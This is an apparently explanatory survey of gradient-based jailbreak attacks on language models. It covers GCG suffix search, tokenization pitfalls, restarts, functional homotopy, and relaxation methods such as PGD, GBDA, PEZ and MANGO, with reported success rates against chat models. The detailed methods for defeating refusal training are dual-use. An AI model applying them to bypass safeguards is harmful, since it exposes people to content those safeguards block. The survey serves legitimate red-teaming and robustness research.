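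Even a suffix that reaches a low loss on the target opening may not produce a harmful answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe a GCG suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of starting with the target text, but the model then finished the answer harmlessly.

### When the text splits into different tokens

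GCG searches over token numbers, but a user of a hosted chatbot can only send text, which the service's tokenizer then splits into tokens. These may differ from the tokens GCG found. Suppose a suffix contains the token "sun" followed by the token "flower". As text, they form "sunflower", and if the vocabulary has a token for that word, the tokenizer will probably use it. The model then receives one token instead of two, and the loss that GCG measured no longer applies.

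Rounding an image to whole brightness levels causes a similar mismatch, but it moves each value by at most half a level. Splitting the text into different tokens can change the number of tokens and their embeddings, so the loss may not stay close to its original value.

The usual remedy is to turn each candidate suffix into text, tokenize it again, and reject the candidate if the tokens have changed. This check misses merges between the suffix and the text around it. If the request ends in "sun" and the suffix starts with "flower", the suffix passes the check on its own, but the two words merge in the full message. The suffix can also merge with the formatting that the chat service adds after it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attacks on language models, therefore tokenizes the whole conversation at once.

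In tests on 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates in all, the stricter check rejected 2% more sequences than existing checks and affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible to produce from text. Together with other corrections, such as fixing misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, the stricter check raised GCG's success rate on some models by up to 28%, with the model, requests and attack algorithm unchanged. That figure covers all the corrections, so the stricter check's share of the gain isn't clear.

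### Success rates in 2023 and since

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, giving each method 20 free tokens and 500 steps. In the first test, the model had to output an exact string, averaging 16 tokens. In the second, it had to make a reasonable attempt at a request that it would normally refuse, and the search found a separate suffix for each request. In the third, the search found one suffix from 25 requests, and the attacker then tried it on 100 new ones.

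| Success rate | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Vicuna complied with requests so readily that the two methods are hard to tell apart on that test. The difference is clearer on the exact strings, because the model has to match every token. Two older methods that relax tokens into mixtures produced none of the exact strings on either model.

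On Llama 2, GCG suffixes optimized for one request worked 56% of the time, while a single shared suffix worked on 84% of requests that were not used in the search. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, and the shared suffix took more compute because the search evaluated each candidate on up to 25 requests. Still, many of the single-request searches probably failed even though a working suffix existed.

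The 2023 paper became well known mostly because its suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the attackers didn't have. The attackers optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% for the requests without a suffix. The loss on the open models kept falling throughout the run, but transfer to the other models rose during the first half and then declined, which looks like overfitting.

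Those commercial models are long out of date, but GCG still works on small open models. The study by Li and colleagues, in its current version, includes models released up to February 2026. With 64 candidates per step, which takes an eighth of the original compute, GCG scored 47.7% on Qwen3-4B, 80.6% on Gemma-3-4B and 77.9% on Qwen3.5-4B. These scores average the graded verdicts of two automatic judges and take the best of ten suffixes, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 rates.

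### Many short searches in place of one long one

If a greedy search can get stuck, an attacker may do better with several short searches than with one long one. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breadth Beats Depth*, with the total fixed at 500 steps. Their method, BOSS, starts with ten GCG runs of 30 steps each. All ten begin from the same suffix and differ only in which candidates they happen to sample. BOSS then selects four of the ten resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. It chooses the final suffix from all 14 produced in the two stages.

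The runs optimise one suffix for 20 requests together, with 128 candidates per step. For each suffix, BOSS first counts how many of the 20 requests have a loss below a threshold, and excludes any suffix that falls too far behind the best on this count. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss over all 20 requests and the average over the ten with the highest losses. It includes the second average because the first can keep improving on requests where the attack already succeeds, while the hard ones still fail.

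On Llama 2 7B Chat, a single GCG run of 500 steps succeeded on 43.7% of 200 test requests and BOSS succeeded on 78.7%, averaged over three repetitions. The rate was 55.0% when Xiao and colleagues used the new ranking only to pick the four suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. A large part of the gain therefore comes from choosing well among finished suffixes. The comparison doesn't include a version with many short runs that uses the plain average loss throughout.

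Another experiment varied the number of starting runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. On average, suffixes chosen from several runs generally worked better on other models than suffixes from a single run, and the best number of runs was often about ten. With more than that, each selected suffix gets fewer steps to improve.

Restarts helped PGD little on photographs, where runs from different starts ended at similar losses. They help much more if token searches end at very different losses. If each short run has a 10% chance of reaching a good suffix, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent runs will reach one. The attacker can tell which run did best, at least on a model whose loss they can compute.

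The preprint's results warrant some caution. The search time on one graphics card fell from 471 to 195 minutes, which Xiao and colleagues credit to the staged design, but both searches run 500 steps with the same number of candidates, so they should take roughly the same compute. A caption in the appendix still describes the standard deviations in its table as placeholders. The prompts also tell the model how to begin its answer, so the success rates are hard to compare with those from 2023.

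The gain also carried over unevenly to models that the search hadn't used. With suffixes from Llama 2, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 82.2% on Yi-1.5-9B and from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5, but only from 73.8% to 75.0% on Vicuna and from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma 7B.

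## Testing whether the gradient picks the right token

If GCG's gradient shortlist is no better than 256 random tokens per position, an attacker could skip the backward pass and would need only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan et al., 2025) tested this by trying every token in the vocabulary and comparing their ranking by actual loss with the gradient's ranking. It concluded that token gradients "offer only marginal improvement over random token selection". The paper's ranking data support this conclusion, but its attack results support it only partly.

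### Why the estimate fails over long distances

Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e and the loss is f(e) = (e − 1)². The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, so the first-order estimate of the loss at any other e is 1 − 2e.

| Move to e = | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
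| 8/255 (a pixel-sized step) | 0.9373 | 0.9382 |

The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, although moving there quadruples the loss, and ranks the best token, at 0.9, third. Because the estimate is a straight line, it always predicts a lower loss for a token further along the downhill direction, even one far past the minimum. The error in this example is exactly e², so the move to 3, which is 96 times as long as the pixel-sized step, has an error about 9,100 times as large (9 compared with about 0.001).

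Wang and colleagues prove that GCG's top-ranked token would be the best choice if the loss were linear, as it is over PGD's much shorter steps. However, the one-dimensional example doesn't show how often the ranking is wrong for real embeddings.

### Every token at eighty positions

To measure this, Wang and colleagues took 20 requests from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests published with GCG, and picked four random positions in the suffix for each. At each position they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the loss. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, this takes 2.56 million forward passes, the same number as ten full GCG runs. For Llama 3 8B, which has 128,256 tokens, it takes about 10.3 million.

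They compared the two orders using rank-biased overlap (RBO), a score from 0 to 1. For each depth d, let A(d) be the share of tokens that the top d of one list has in common with the top d of the other. RBO is a weighted average of these shares:

RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. If we label the four tokens in the example above by their estimated values, the estimated order is 3, 1.5, 0.9, −0.5 and the true order is 0.9, 1.5, −0.5, 3. The top tokens differ, so A(1) is 0. The top two have one token in common, so A(2) is 1/2. A(3) is 2/3 and A(4) is 1. The plain average is 0.54. With p = 0.5, each depth counts half as much as the one before, and the average is 0.29.

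| RBO with the true order | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient's order | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

The gradient ranks tokens barely better than chance, which fits the near-zero correlation that *Faster-GCG* reported. For image attacks, Wang and colleagues cite a typical score above 0.90 from an earlier paper by two of them, but they don't say what that experiment ranked, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

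The random scores of 0.50 are odd, because the paper describes RBO as putting more weight on the top of the list. Two random orders of 32,000 tokens share, on average, d/32,000 of their top d tokens. Averaging these shares equally over all depths gives about 0.50, whereas setting p to 0.9, which favours the top, would give about 0.0003. So the published scores seem to weight all depths equally, in which case the 256 tokens that GCG shortlists account for less than 1% of the depths.

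This makes the score a poor test of the shortlist. If the gradient ranked the best 256 of 32,000 tokens perfectly and the rest at random, its score would be only about 0.535. If the shortlist contained 26 of the best 256 tokens, when chance would give 2, the score would rise by about 0.003. The measured gains of 0.005 to 0.017 could come either from a shortlist that is much better than chance or from slight agreement spread over the whole vocabulary.

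### What the shortlist needs to contain

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that the gradient only has to put enough useful tokens on the shortlist, because GCG checks each candidate's exact loss. In the example, a shortlist of two would contain the tokens at 3 and 1.5. A search that checks both would pick 1.5 and lower the loss from 1 to 0.25, even though the gradient ranked 3 first and it was the worst of the four tokens.

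Even a gradient that is only modestly better than chance at picking swaps can help a lot. Suppose one swap in 1,000 lowers the loss. A step that checks 512 random swaps then has a 40% chance of finding at least one that does. If the gradient produces a shortlist in which five swaps in 1,000 lower the loss, the chance is 92%.

The order within the shortlist may matter less. *ADAPT* (2026) examined GCG on a harmless task, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. The swaps that improved the result were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of the shortlist. But GCG only tests tokens from its shortlist, so we can't use this result to compare the shortlist with the rest of the vocabulary.

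*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the gradient's top-ranked tokens are useful. The paper compares GCG using a shortlist of only 4 tokens per position and 20 candidates per step with the default of 256 and 512. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the small search made the model output the exact target text for 54% of requests, against 60% for the default, and took 3 minutes per request instead of 85. The gap was larger on Mistral 7B (73% against 95%) and Llama 2 13B (37% against 58%). If the ranking were noise, the small search would amount to trying 20 random swaps per step, which seems unlikely to get so close to the default on Llama 2 7B. The study did not include a random search of the same size to confirm this.

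### Gradient swaps against random swaps

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap in full attacks, though with a larger search. Their random search works like GCG but draws replacement tokens from the whole vocabulary, without using a gradient. They ran both methods on 200 requests and had an automatic judge score the answers. On Mistral and Vicuna, both methods succeeded on at least 98% of requests within 500 steps, so their results differ clearly only on the Llama models.

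| Success rate | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| Random swaps, 500 steps | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| GCG, 1,000 steps | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| Random swaps, 1,000 steps | 47.0% | 37.5% |

With equal steps, GCG leads random search by 11 to 26 points. Wang and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because they timed a GCG step at 85% longer than a random one, so 500 GCG steps take as long as 925 random steps. The closest match in their results compares GCG at 500 steps with random search at 1,000, which gives random search about 8% more time.

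With equal time, GCG loses its lead on Llama 3, where random search scores 47.0% and GCG 44.5%. That is a difference of five requests out of 200 and could easily be chance. On Llama 2, GCG keeps most of its lead, scoring 53.5% to random search's 37.5%, a difference of 32 requests. The paper also reports two different success rates for GCG on Llama 2 at 1,000 steps, 63.5% in one table and 69.5% in another.

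The 85% is hard to reconcile with the operation count. Gradients account for 0.6% of the operations in a GCG run with 512 candidates per step. By that count, a gradient would add 85% to a step only if the search checked three or four candidates. But a graphics card runs many candidates in parallel, so 512 forward passes can take much less than 512 times as long as one.

Other timings differ on how much of GCG's running time the gradient takes. When Ciosek and colleagues removed the backward pass from GCG, they could attack 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second, so the gradient had taken between a third and two thirds of the time. In the timings by Li, Guo and colleagues, a search with 26 times as many candidates took 28 times as long, so the gradient took almost none of the time. For an attacker with a set-up like Li and Guo's, it makes sense to compare the methods at equal numbers of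 steps, and GCG does better in that comparison on both Llama models.

The random search may also consider only one position at a time, as AutoPrompt does, since that is how the paper writes the algorithm. GCG samples across all positions at once, so some of its lead here may come from that difference and not from the gradient. A thousand steps may also be too few for random search, since an earlier attack that Wang and colleagues cite allowed up to 10,000, and one gradient-free method has matched GCG at equal compute.

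### Changing the gradient

Another way to test whether the gradient matters is to change it and keep the rest of the search the same. Li, Guo and colleagues did this by altering the backward pass. Each of a language model's stacked blocks takes a vector z, computes a correction R(z) and outputs z + R(z), so the backward pass multiplies the gradient by 1 + R′(z) at each block. The researchers multiplied it by 1 + 0.5·R′(z) instead, which halves the contribution of the corrections.

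The modified gradient guided token swaps better than the true gradient did. With the small search on Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of requests where the model gave the exact target text from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate from 38% to 62%. In most blocks, the gradient through the correction partly cancelled the gradient through the unchanged copy of z. To see which branch mattered more, Li, Guo and colleagues changed one token of a prompt at random and inserted the resulting internal values into the run on the original prompt, one branch at a time. The values in the copy branch affected the loss far more than those in the correction branch.

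They took the idea from transfer attacks on image classifiers. They treat GCG as a transfer attack too, because its gradient comes from a version of the model that accepts continuous mixtures of tokens, while the swaps have to work on a version that accepts only real tokens. The analogy is imperfect, and copying a different image technique directly lowered the exact-match rate from 54% to 44%, because that technique relies on a relation between internal values and loss that is weak in language models. It helped after they restricted it to the last token of the prompt, where the relation is strong. The two techniques together reached 87%, still in 3 minutes per request, while default GCG reached 60% in 85 minutes. These gains come only from changing the gradient, so the quality of the shortlist affects the search.

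To reduce computation, Ciosek and colleagues trained a linear function to approximate the gradient from the model's internal values at an intermediate layer, so the attack needs no backward pass. They trained it on the suffixes from every step of GCG runs on 80 requests, plus seven variants of each suffix, for 16,640 examples in total. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the exact check of each candidate.

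| Success rate after 25 steps | Random suffix, no search | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public sets of harmful requests. The confidence intervals for exact and predicted gradients overlap in every row. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, neither version exceeded 5%.

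Gradients predicted in the same way did much worse when the attack changed embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens. Ten steps of PGD on the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 72.1% of requests with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that errors build up over the steps. PGD follows each gradient without checking the result, whereas GCG can discard bad candidates, which would explain why GCG still works with less accurate gradients.

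We can't tell from these results how much the gradient contributes to GCG. The random baseline in the table is a single random suffix, used unchanged, so it shows only that the search helps. Ciosek and colleagues say that it isn't a GCG variant with random proposals. Such a variant, run with the same 25 steps and the same exact checks, could have shown whether the predicted gradient preserves useful information or whether GCG does nearly as well without it. Wang and colleagues found a gap between GCG and random swaps on Llama 2, which favours the view that the gradient is useful, but they used other requests and much longer runs.

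### Weakening the model first

Wang and colleagues concluded that token gradients don't help much, so they applied gradients to the model's weights, which are continuous. They call the method functional homotopy, after a mathematical technique that solves a hard problem by starting from an easy version and gradually changing it into the hard one.

They motivate it with a proof that finding the best input is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The proof builds a small network whose inputs are true-or-false choices and whose loss reaches a set minimum only if the choices satisfy a given list of logical conditions. Minimising the loss would therefore solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. The proof covers networks built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that any particular language model is hard to attack, but it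 suggests that a good attack has to exploit something specific about language models.

The method has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model so that it complies with harmful requests, and saves its weights at many points along the way. These checkpoints range from almost the original model to one that refuses very little.
2. The attacker searches for a suffix on a weakened checkpoint, where success is easy, using random swaps.
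3. That suffix becomes the starting point for the search on a checkpoint closer to the original, and the attacker repeats this until the suffix works on the original model.

Neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to one that works on the next. Starting each search from the previous suffix therefore makes it less likely to get stuck in a local minimum. To save time, the attacker uses a binary search to skip some checkpoints.

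After 1,000 steps, functional homotopy with random swaps succeeded on 99.5% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 37.5% for random swaps alone. On Llama 3, the rates were 76.5% and 47.0%. The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes and was shared across all 200 requests, so it added about 6 seconds to each, while an attack of 1,000 steps took around an hour. Each checkpoint is a 49 MB set of extra weights.

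Those step counts make the method look more efficient than it is. When the search failed on a checkpoint, Wang and colleagues discarded the suffix and moved to a weaker checkpoint without counting the steps already taken. Some requests therefore took more than 1,000 steps, though the paper doesn't report how many more, and the comparison with GCG isn't at equal compute.

Replacing the random swaps with GCG made almost no difference once the search had a good starting point. Functional homotopy with GCG scored 99.0% on Llama 2 and 77.5% on Llama 3, within a point of the version with random swaps. The gradient seems to help most when the search starts far from a solution.

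A suffix that works on the original model doesn't always work on weakened copies of it. In the first version of their paper (2024), Wang and colleagues took 50 requests with a successful suffix on the original model and tried the same suffixes on the checkpoints. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, many of the suffixes stopped working as the fine-tuning went on. The set of working suffixes shifts as the weights change, which may be why a search that moves between nearby checkpoints does better than one that goes straight from a weak model to the original.

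GCG had failed on more than a third of the same requests after 1,000 steps, but the 99.5% success rate on Llama 2 means that a working suffix existed for nearly all of those failures.

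## Relaxing tokens into mixtures and rounding them back

Functional homotopy takes small steps in the model's weights. An attacker can also take small steps in the input by letting each suffix position hold a mixture of tokens, optimising the mixtures with ordinary gradient steps and rounding the result to real tokens. This approach, called relaxation, did badly against chatbots at first. GBDA and PEZ, two older methods that optimise continuous vectors and round them, produced none of the exact strings in the 2023 comparison with GCG. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a version of PGD could match GCG's results up to ten times faster.

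### From one-hot rows to mixtures

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can be written as a table with 20 one-hot rows. Geisler and colleagues relax the table by allowing entries between 0 and 1, with each row adding up to 1. If the vocabulary is milk, tea, coffee and rain, the row (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) means 60% tea and 40% coffee. The model's input for this row is 0.6 times the embedding of tea plus 0.4 times the embedding of coffee.

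The set of all such rows is a simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the real tokens and whose other points are mixtures. An attacker can move across it in arbitrarily small steps.

Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss for all 640,000 entries of the table and move every entry a little way against it.
2. Move each row to the nearest point of the simplex, because the gradient step may have made entries negative or changed their sum. This is the simplex projection.
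3. Push each row towards a corner, so that it is less mixed. This is the entropy projection.
4. Take the token with the largest entry in each row, an operation called argmax, and compute the exact loss of the resulting text.

The next step continues from the mixtures, not from the rounded text. The attack keeps the best text it has measured and returns it at the end. According to a 2025 description of the method by Geisler and colleagues, the attack also converts the chosen tokens to text and back before measuring the loss, so that a user could type the result. After 100 steps without improvement, the attack restarts, half the time from its best text and half the time from a text that did well on another request in the same batch.

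A step takes a forward and a backward pass on the mixtures and a forward pass on the rounded text, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. A GCG step with 512 candidates uses about as much as 515 forward passes.

### Projecting onto the simplex

Geisler and colleagues project onto the simplex using a rule that Duchi and colleagues published in 2008. The rule subtracts the same number ψ from every entry and sets any negative results to zero. To find ψ, it sorts the entries and works out how many of the largest to keep. If it keeps k entries, ψ is their sum minus 1, divided by k. It uses the largest k for which every kept entry is greater than ψ.

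Suppose a row is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a gradient step moves it to (0.7, 0.5, −0.1).

| Entries kept | ψ | Smallest kept entry | Greater than ψ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7 − 1) / 1 = −0.3 | 0.7 | yes |
| 2 | (1.2 − 1) / 2 = 0.1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | (1.1 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.03 | −0.1 | no |

The rule therefore keeps two entries and subtracts 0.1, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). An attacker could instead set the negative entry to zero and divide the others by their sum, but the result, about (0.58, 0.42, 0), is slightly further from (0.7, 0.5, −0.1).

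The rule needs a sort because the entries of a row must sum to 1, whereas pixel clipping treats each value separately. The sort adds little computation. Sorting 32,000 numbers takes roughly half a million comparisons, or 10 million for all 20 rows, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process a single token.

The projection also keeps the move short. The simplex is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so projecting onto it never takes a point further from where the step began. In the example, the gradient step has length 0.41 and the row ends up 0.24 from its starting point. If the first-order estimate was good over the gradient step, the projection doesn't move the row to a distant point where the estimate fails.

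### Projecting onto text

Real tokens are isolated points, so rounding after every step undoes any step that doesn't end closer to another token, as in the earlier example of tea and coffee. If a step does end closer to another token, rounding moves the input all the way there, however small the step was. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that methods which round after every update can get stuck when their steps are undone, and may need a lot of tuning to avoid this.

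Rounding only once, at the end, lets the short steps add up, but the final jump to actual tokens can undo their progress. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which replacing well-trained continuous vectors with the nearest tokens "strongly degrades performance".

Rounding to the nearest token can change the loss substantially, because the distance between embeddings does not reflect what the model computes from them. Words such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings, but if the target text is "Wear a warm coat", changing "It is cold" to "It is hot" should raise the loss a great deal. Rounding errors are also less likely to cancel over twenty tokens than over a photograph's thousands of values.

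### What the loss of a mixture can hide

Suppose again that embeddings are single numbers, with tea at 0, milk at 0.5 and coffee at 1, and that the loss at a point e is 10(e − 0.4)².

| Input | Position e | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0 | 1.6 |
| Milk | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Coffee | 1 | 3.6 |
| 60% tea, 40% coffee | 0.4 | 0 |

The mixture has a perfect loss, although neither token in it does well alone. The gradient there is zero, so the search stops. Argmax then picks tea, which has a loss of 1.6. Milk would have a far lower loss, but the mixture gives it no weight, and with a zero gradient the search does not add any.

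The relaxation gap is the rise in loss when the attacker rounds a relaxed solution to real tokens, here from 0 to 1.6. It arises because the model's output for the averaged embedding isn't the average of its outputs for tea and for coffee. If the attacker instead picked tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, the average loss would be 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 2.4.

That average is never lower than the loss of the better token, so a search that minimised it would gain nothing from a mixture and could finish with a single token at each position. But computing it exactly takes a forward pass for every text that the mixtures allow, and with only ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions there are 10²⁰ texts.

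A low relaxed loss is weak evidence that a working text exists. Every real token is a corner of the simplex, so the best mixture has a loss at least as low as the best text, and possibly much lower. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that effective real prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones. An attacker who can insert embeddings directly avoids this problem because the embeddings never have to be converted back to tokens.

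### Pushing the mixtures towards real tokens

Rounding changes a row less when the row is close to a corner. The entropy projection uses the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where p runs over the row's entries, to measure how mixed a row is. The index is 0 for a single token, 0.48 for a 60/40 mixture and 0.9 for an even mixture of ten tokens.

Among rows that use the same tokens, those with the same index are equally far from the even mixture, so the attack can lower the index by moving a row directly away from that mixture. To lower the 60/40 row's index to 0.32, it moves the row three times as far from 50/50, which gives 80/20. In the tea and coffee example, the relaxed loss rises from 0 to 0.4 and the gap falls from 1.6 to 1.2. The gradient is no longer zero, so the search can continue.

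With more than two tokens, this move can make an entry negative. The attack then repeats the simplex projection, and the row may miss the requested index, though Geisler and colleagues say it reaches the index over repeated steps. In the version described in 2025, the attack adjusts the strength of the push as it runs, based on the difference between the relaxed loss and the rounded loss.

The pseudocode in both papers seems to have a comparison reversed. As printed, it would leave the 60/40 row unchanged and pull a 90/10 row back to 80/20, which makes rows more mixed. Both papers describe the opposite aim in their text, so this is probably a misprint, but it could mislead anyone who implements the attack from the pseudocode.

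The entropy projection may matter less than Geisler and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they credit the method's success to careful control of the relaxation error. When they switched off parts of the attack on Vicuna 7B, the average loss was 0.092 with neither the entropy projection nor a second addition, 0.085 with the second addition alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.014, so these differences could be due to chance. They conclude that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the choice of relaxation.

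The second addition lets the suffix change length. Each token gets a number m between 0 and 1, and the attack adds the logarithm of m to the attention scores that control how much other positions draw on that token. The logarithm is 0 at m = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, and minus infinity at m = 0, which removes the token's influence. Gradient steps on m can therefore gradually add or remove a token, whereas GCG's one-for-one swaps keep the suffix length fixed.

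### Sampling from the mixture

Other methods differ mainly in when and how they round. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which tries to minimise the average loss over random texts instead of the loss on a single averaged input. GBDA stores a score for every token at every position. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, turns the scores at each position into probabilities.

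To draw a sample, GBDA adds random noise to each score, divides by a temperature and applies the softmax. If tea and coffee have scores of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for tea and 0.5 for coffee, so the scores become 1.2 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the sample is 67% tea and 33% coffee. At a temperature of 0.1, it is 99.9% tea, which is almost a real token. Other draws of the noise favour coffee, and with a suitable kind of noise they do so 27% of the time, the same as coffee's original probability.

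The samples are still mixtures, so the loss has a gradient, and at a low temperature the model's input is close to real text. But a nearly pure sample hardly changes when the scores change. In this example, the sample is about 24 times less sensitive to the scores at the lower temperature. Geisler and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't force the underlying probabilities to settle on one token, so the distribution may remain spread out even when individual samples look like real text.

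Guo and colleagues found that some samples fail even when the optimisation has succeeded, so they draw several and stop at the first that works. This was enough to fool text classifiers. In classifying news by topic, the accuracy of BERT, then a widely used language model, fell from 95.1% to 2.5% under the attack. However, an attack on a classifier succeeds if the model chooses any wrong label, while a token-forcing attack has to make the model produce one particular text.

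### Rounding before each gradient

PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, keeps two versions of the suffix, one made of continuous vectors and one made of the nearest real tokens. Each step computes the gradient at the real tokens but applies it to the continuous vectors. Suppose tea is at 0 and coffee at 1, the gradient at tea is −2, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the vector. The vector moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token changes from tea to coffee. If the attacker rounded the vector to the nearest token after every step, it would return to 0 each time.

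Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on training neural networks with binary weights, which had found that keeping a continuous copy of the weights gives better results than rounding them between steps. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent whose intermediate points need not be real tokens.

PEZ measures every loss on real text, so it has no relaxation gap while it runs. However, the gradient at a real token poorly predicts how the loss changes over a long jump. In the example, if the gradient at coffee is +2, the vector goes back to 0.4, where the nearest token is tea again, and the search alternates between the two forever. GCG uses the same gradient but checks hundreds of candidates before it changes anything.

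PEZ does better on the task it was designed for, finding prompts that make an image generator imitate a given picture. With 8 tokens on a set of web images, its prompts scored 0.697 for similarity between the original and generated images. A tool that combines captions with a bank of keywords scored 0.539 when limited to 8 tokens and 0.707 with about 77. This task is much more forgiving than producing an exact target string, because many different prompts can lead to a similar picture.

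### Fixing one token at a time

Rounding every position at once lets the errors add up. MANGO, the method in Gaiński and Bałazy's *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023), therefore rounds one position at a time and optimises the remaining mixtures again after each rounding to compensate, until every position holds a real token. It starts with the most mixed position, because rounding that one is likely to do the most harm and many other positions are still free to adjust.

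To choose the token for that row, MANGO scores each option by its weight in the mixture and by how well the move towards it aligns with the gradient. Like GCG, it uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then runs the model on the best few and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Gaiński and Bałazy compared MANGO with GBDA and with a naive version that rounds all positions together, using the same loss for all three. The table gives the accuracy of BERT classifiers after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

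| Accuracy | No attack | Naive rounding | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Film reviews | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Business reviews | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |

They also plotted the loss during the attack, averaged over nine film reviews. The naive version, the weakest attack of the three, reached the lowest loss while its tokens were still mixtures, but its loss rose sharply when it rounded them. GBDA had a higher relaxed loss but a much smaller gap between its relaxed and rounded losses. MANGO's loss jumped at each rounding, fell again during the next round of optimisation, and finished lowest.

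MANGO queried the model about five times as often as the naive version on news and 16 times as often on film reviews, so its advantage isn't all due to better rounding. The number of queries grows with the length of the text. The experiments covered only classifiers, where the attacker rewrites a whole text and tries to keep its meaning, so they don't show how well the method would work on a short suffix against a chatbot.

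### Multiplying instead of subtracting

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) keeps the relaxed table but avoids the simplex projection. Its update multiplies each entry x by exp(−ηg), where g is the entry's gradient and η is the step size, and then divides each row by its sum, so entries can't become negative and every row adds up to 1.

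In the projection example, subtracting the gradient step changed the entries of the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.3. If we instead multiply the entries by exp(0.2), exp(0.2) and exp(−0.3) and rescale, we get about (0.54, 0.33, 0.13). The simplex projection removed the third token, but here its weight only shrinks and never reaches exactly zero, however many steps follow.

The rows therefore stay mixed unless something else concentrates them. Biswas and colleagues add two loss terms that grow stronger during the run. The first penalises a row when its largest entry is small. The second is an entropy term that, as printed, rewards mixing, so the concentration must come from the first. With both terms, the largest entry in each row was much higher on average than without them.

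The paper proves that the basic method converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth and the steps are small. The proof doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which includes Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each entry. It also doesn't cover the text produced by rounding. In the tea and coffee example, the gradient is zero at the misleading 60/40 mixture.

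### Sixty seconds on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 harmful requests, using one graphics card. The main results are for Vicuna 1.3 7B, an open chatbot from 2023.

| | Success rate at 60 seconds | Steps per second | Steps in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 | about 1,700 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 | about 18 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 | about 1,760 |

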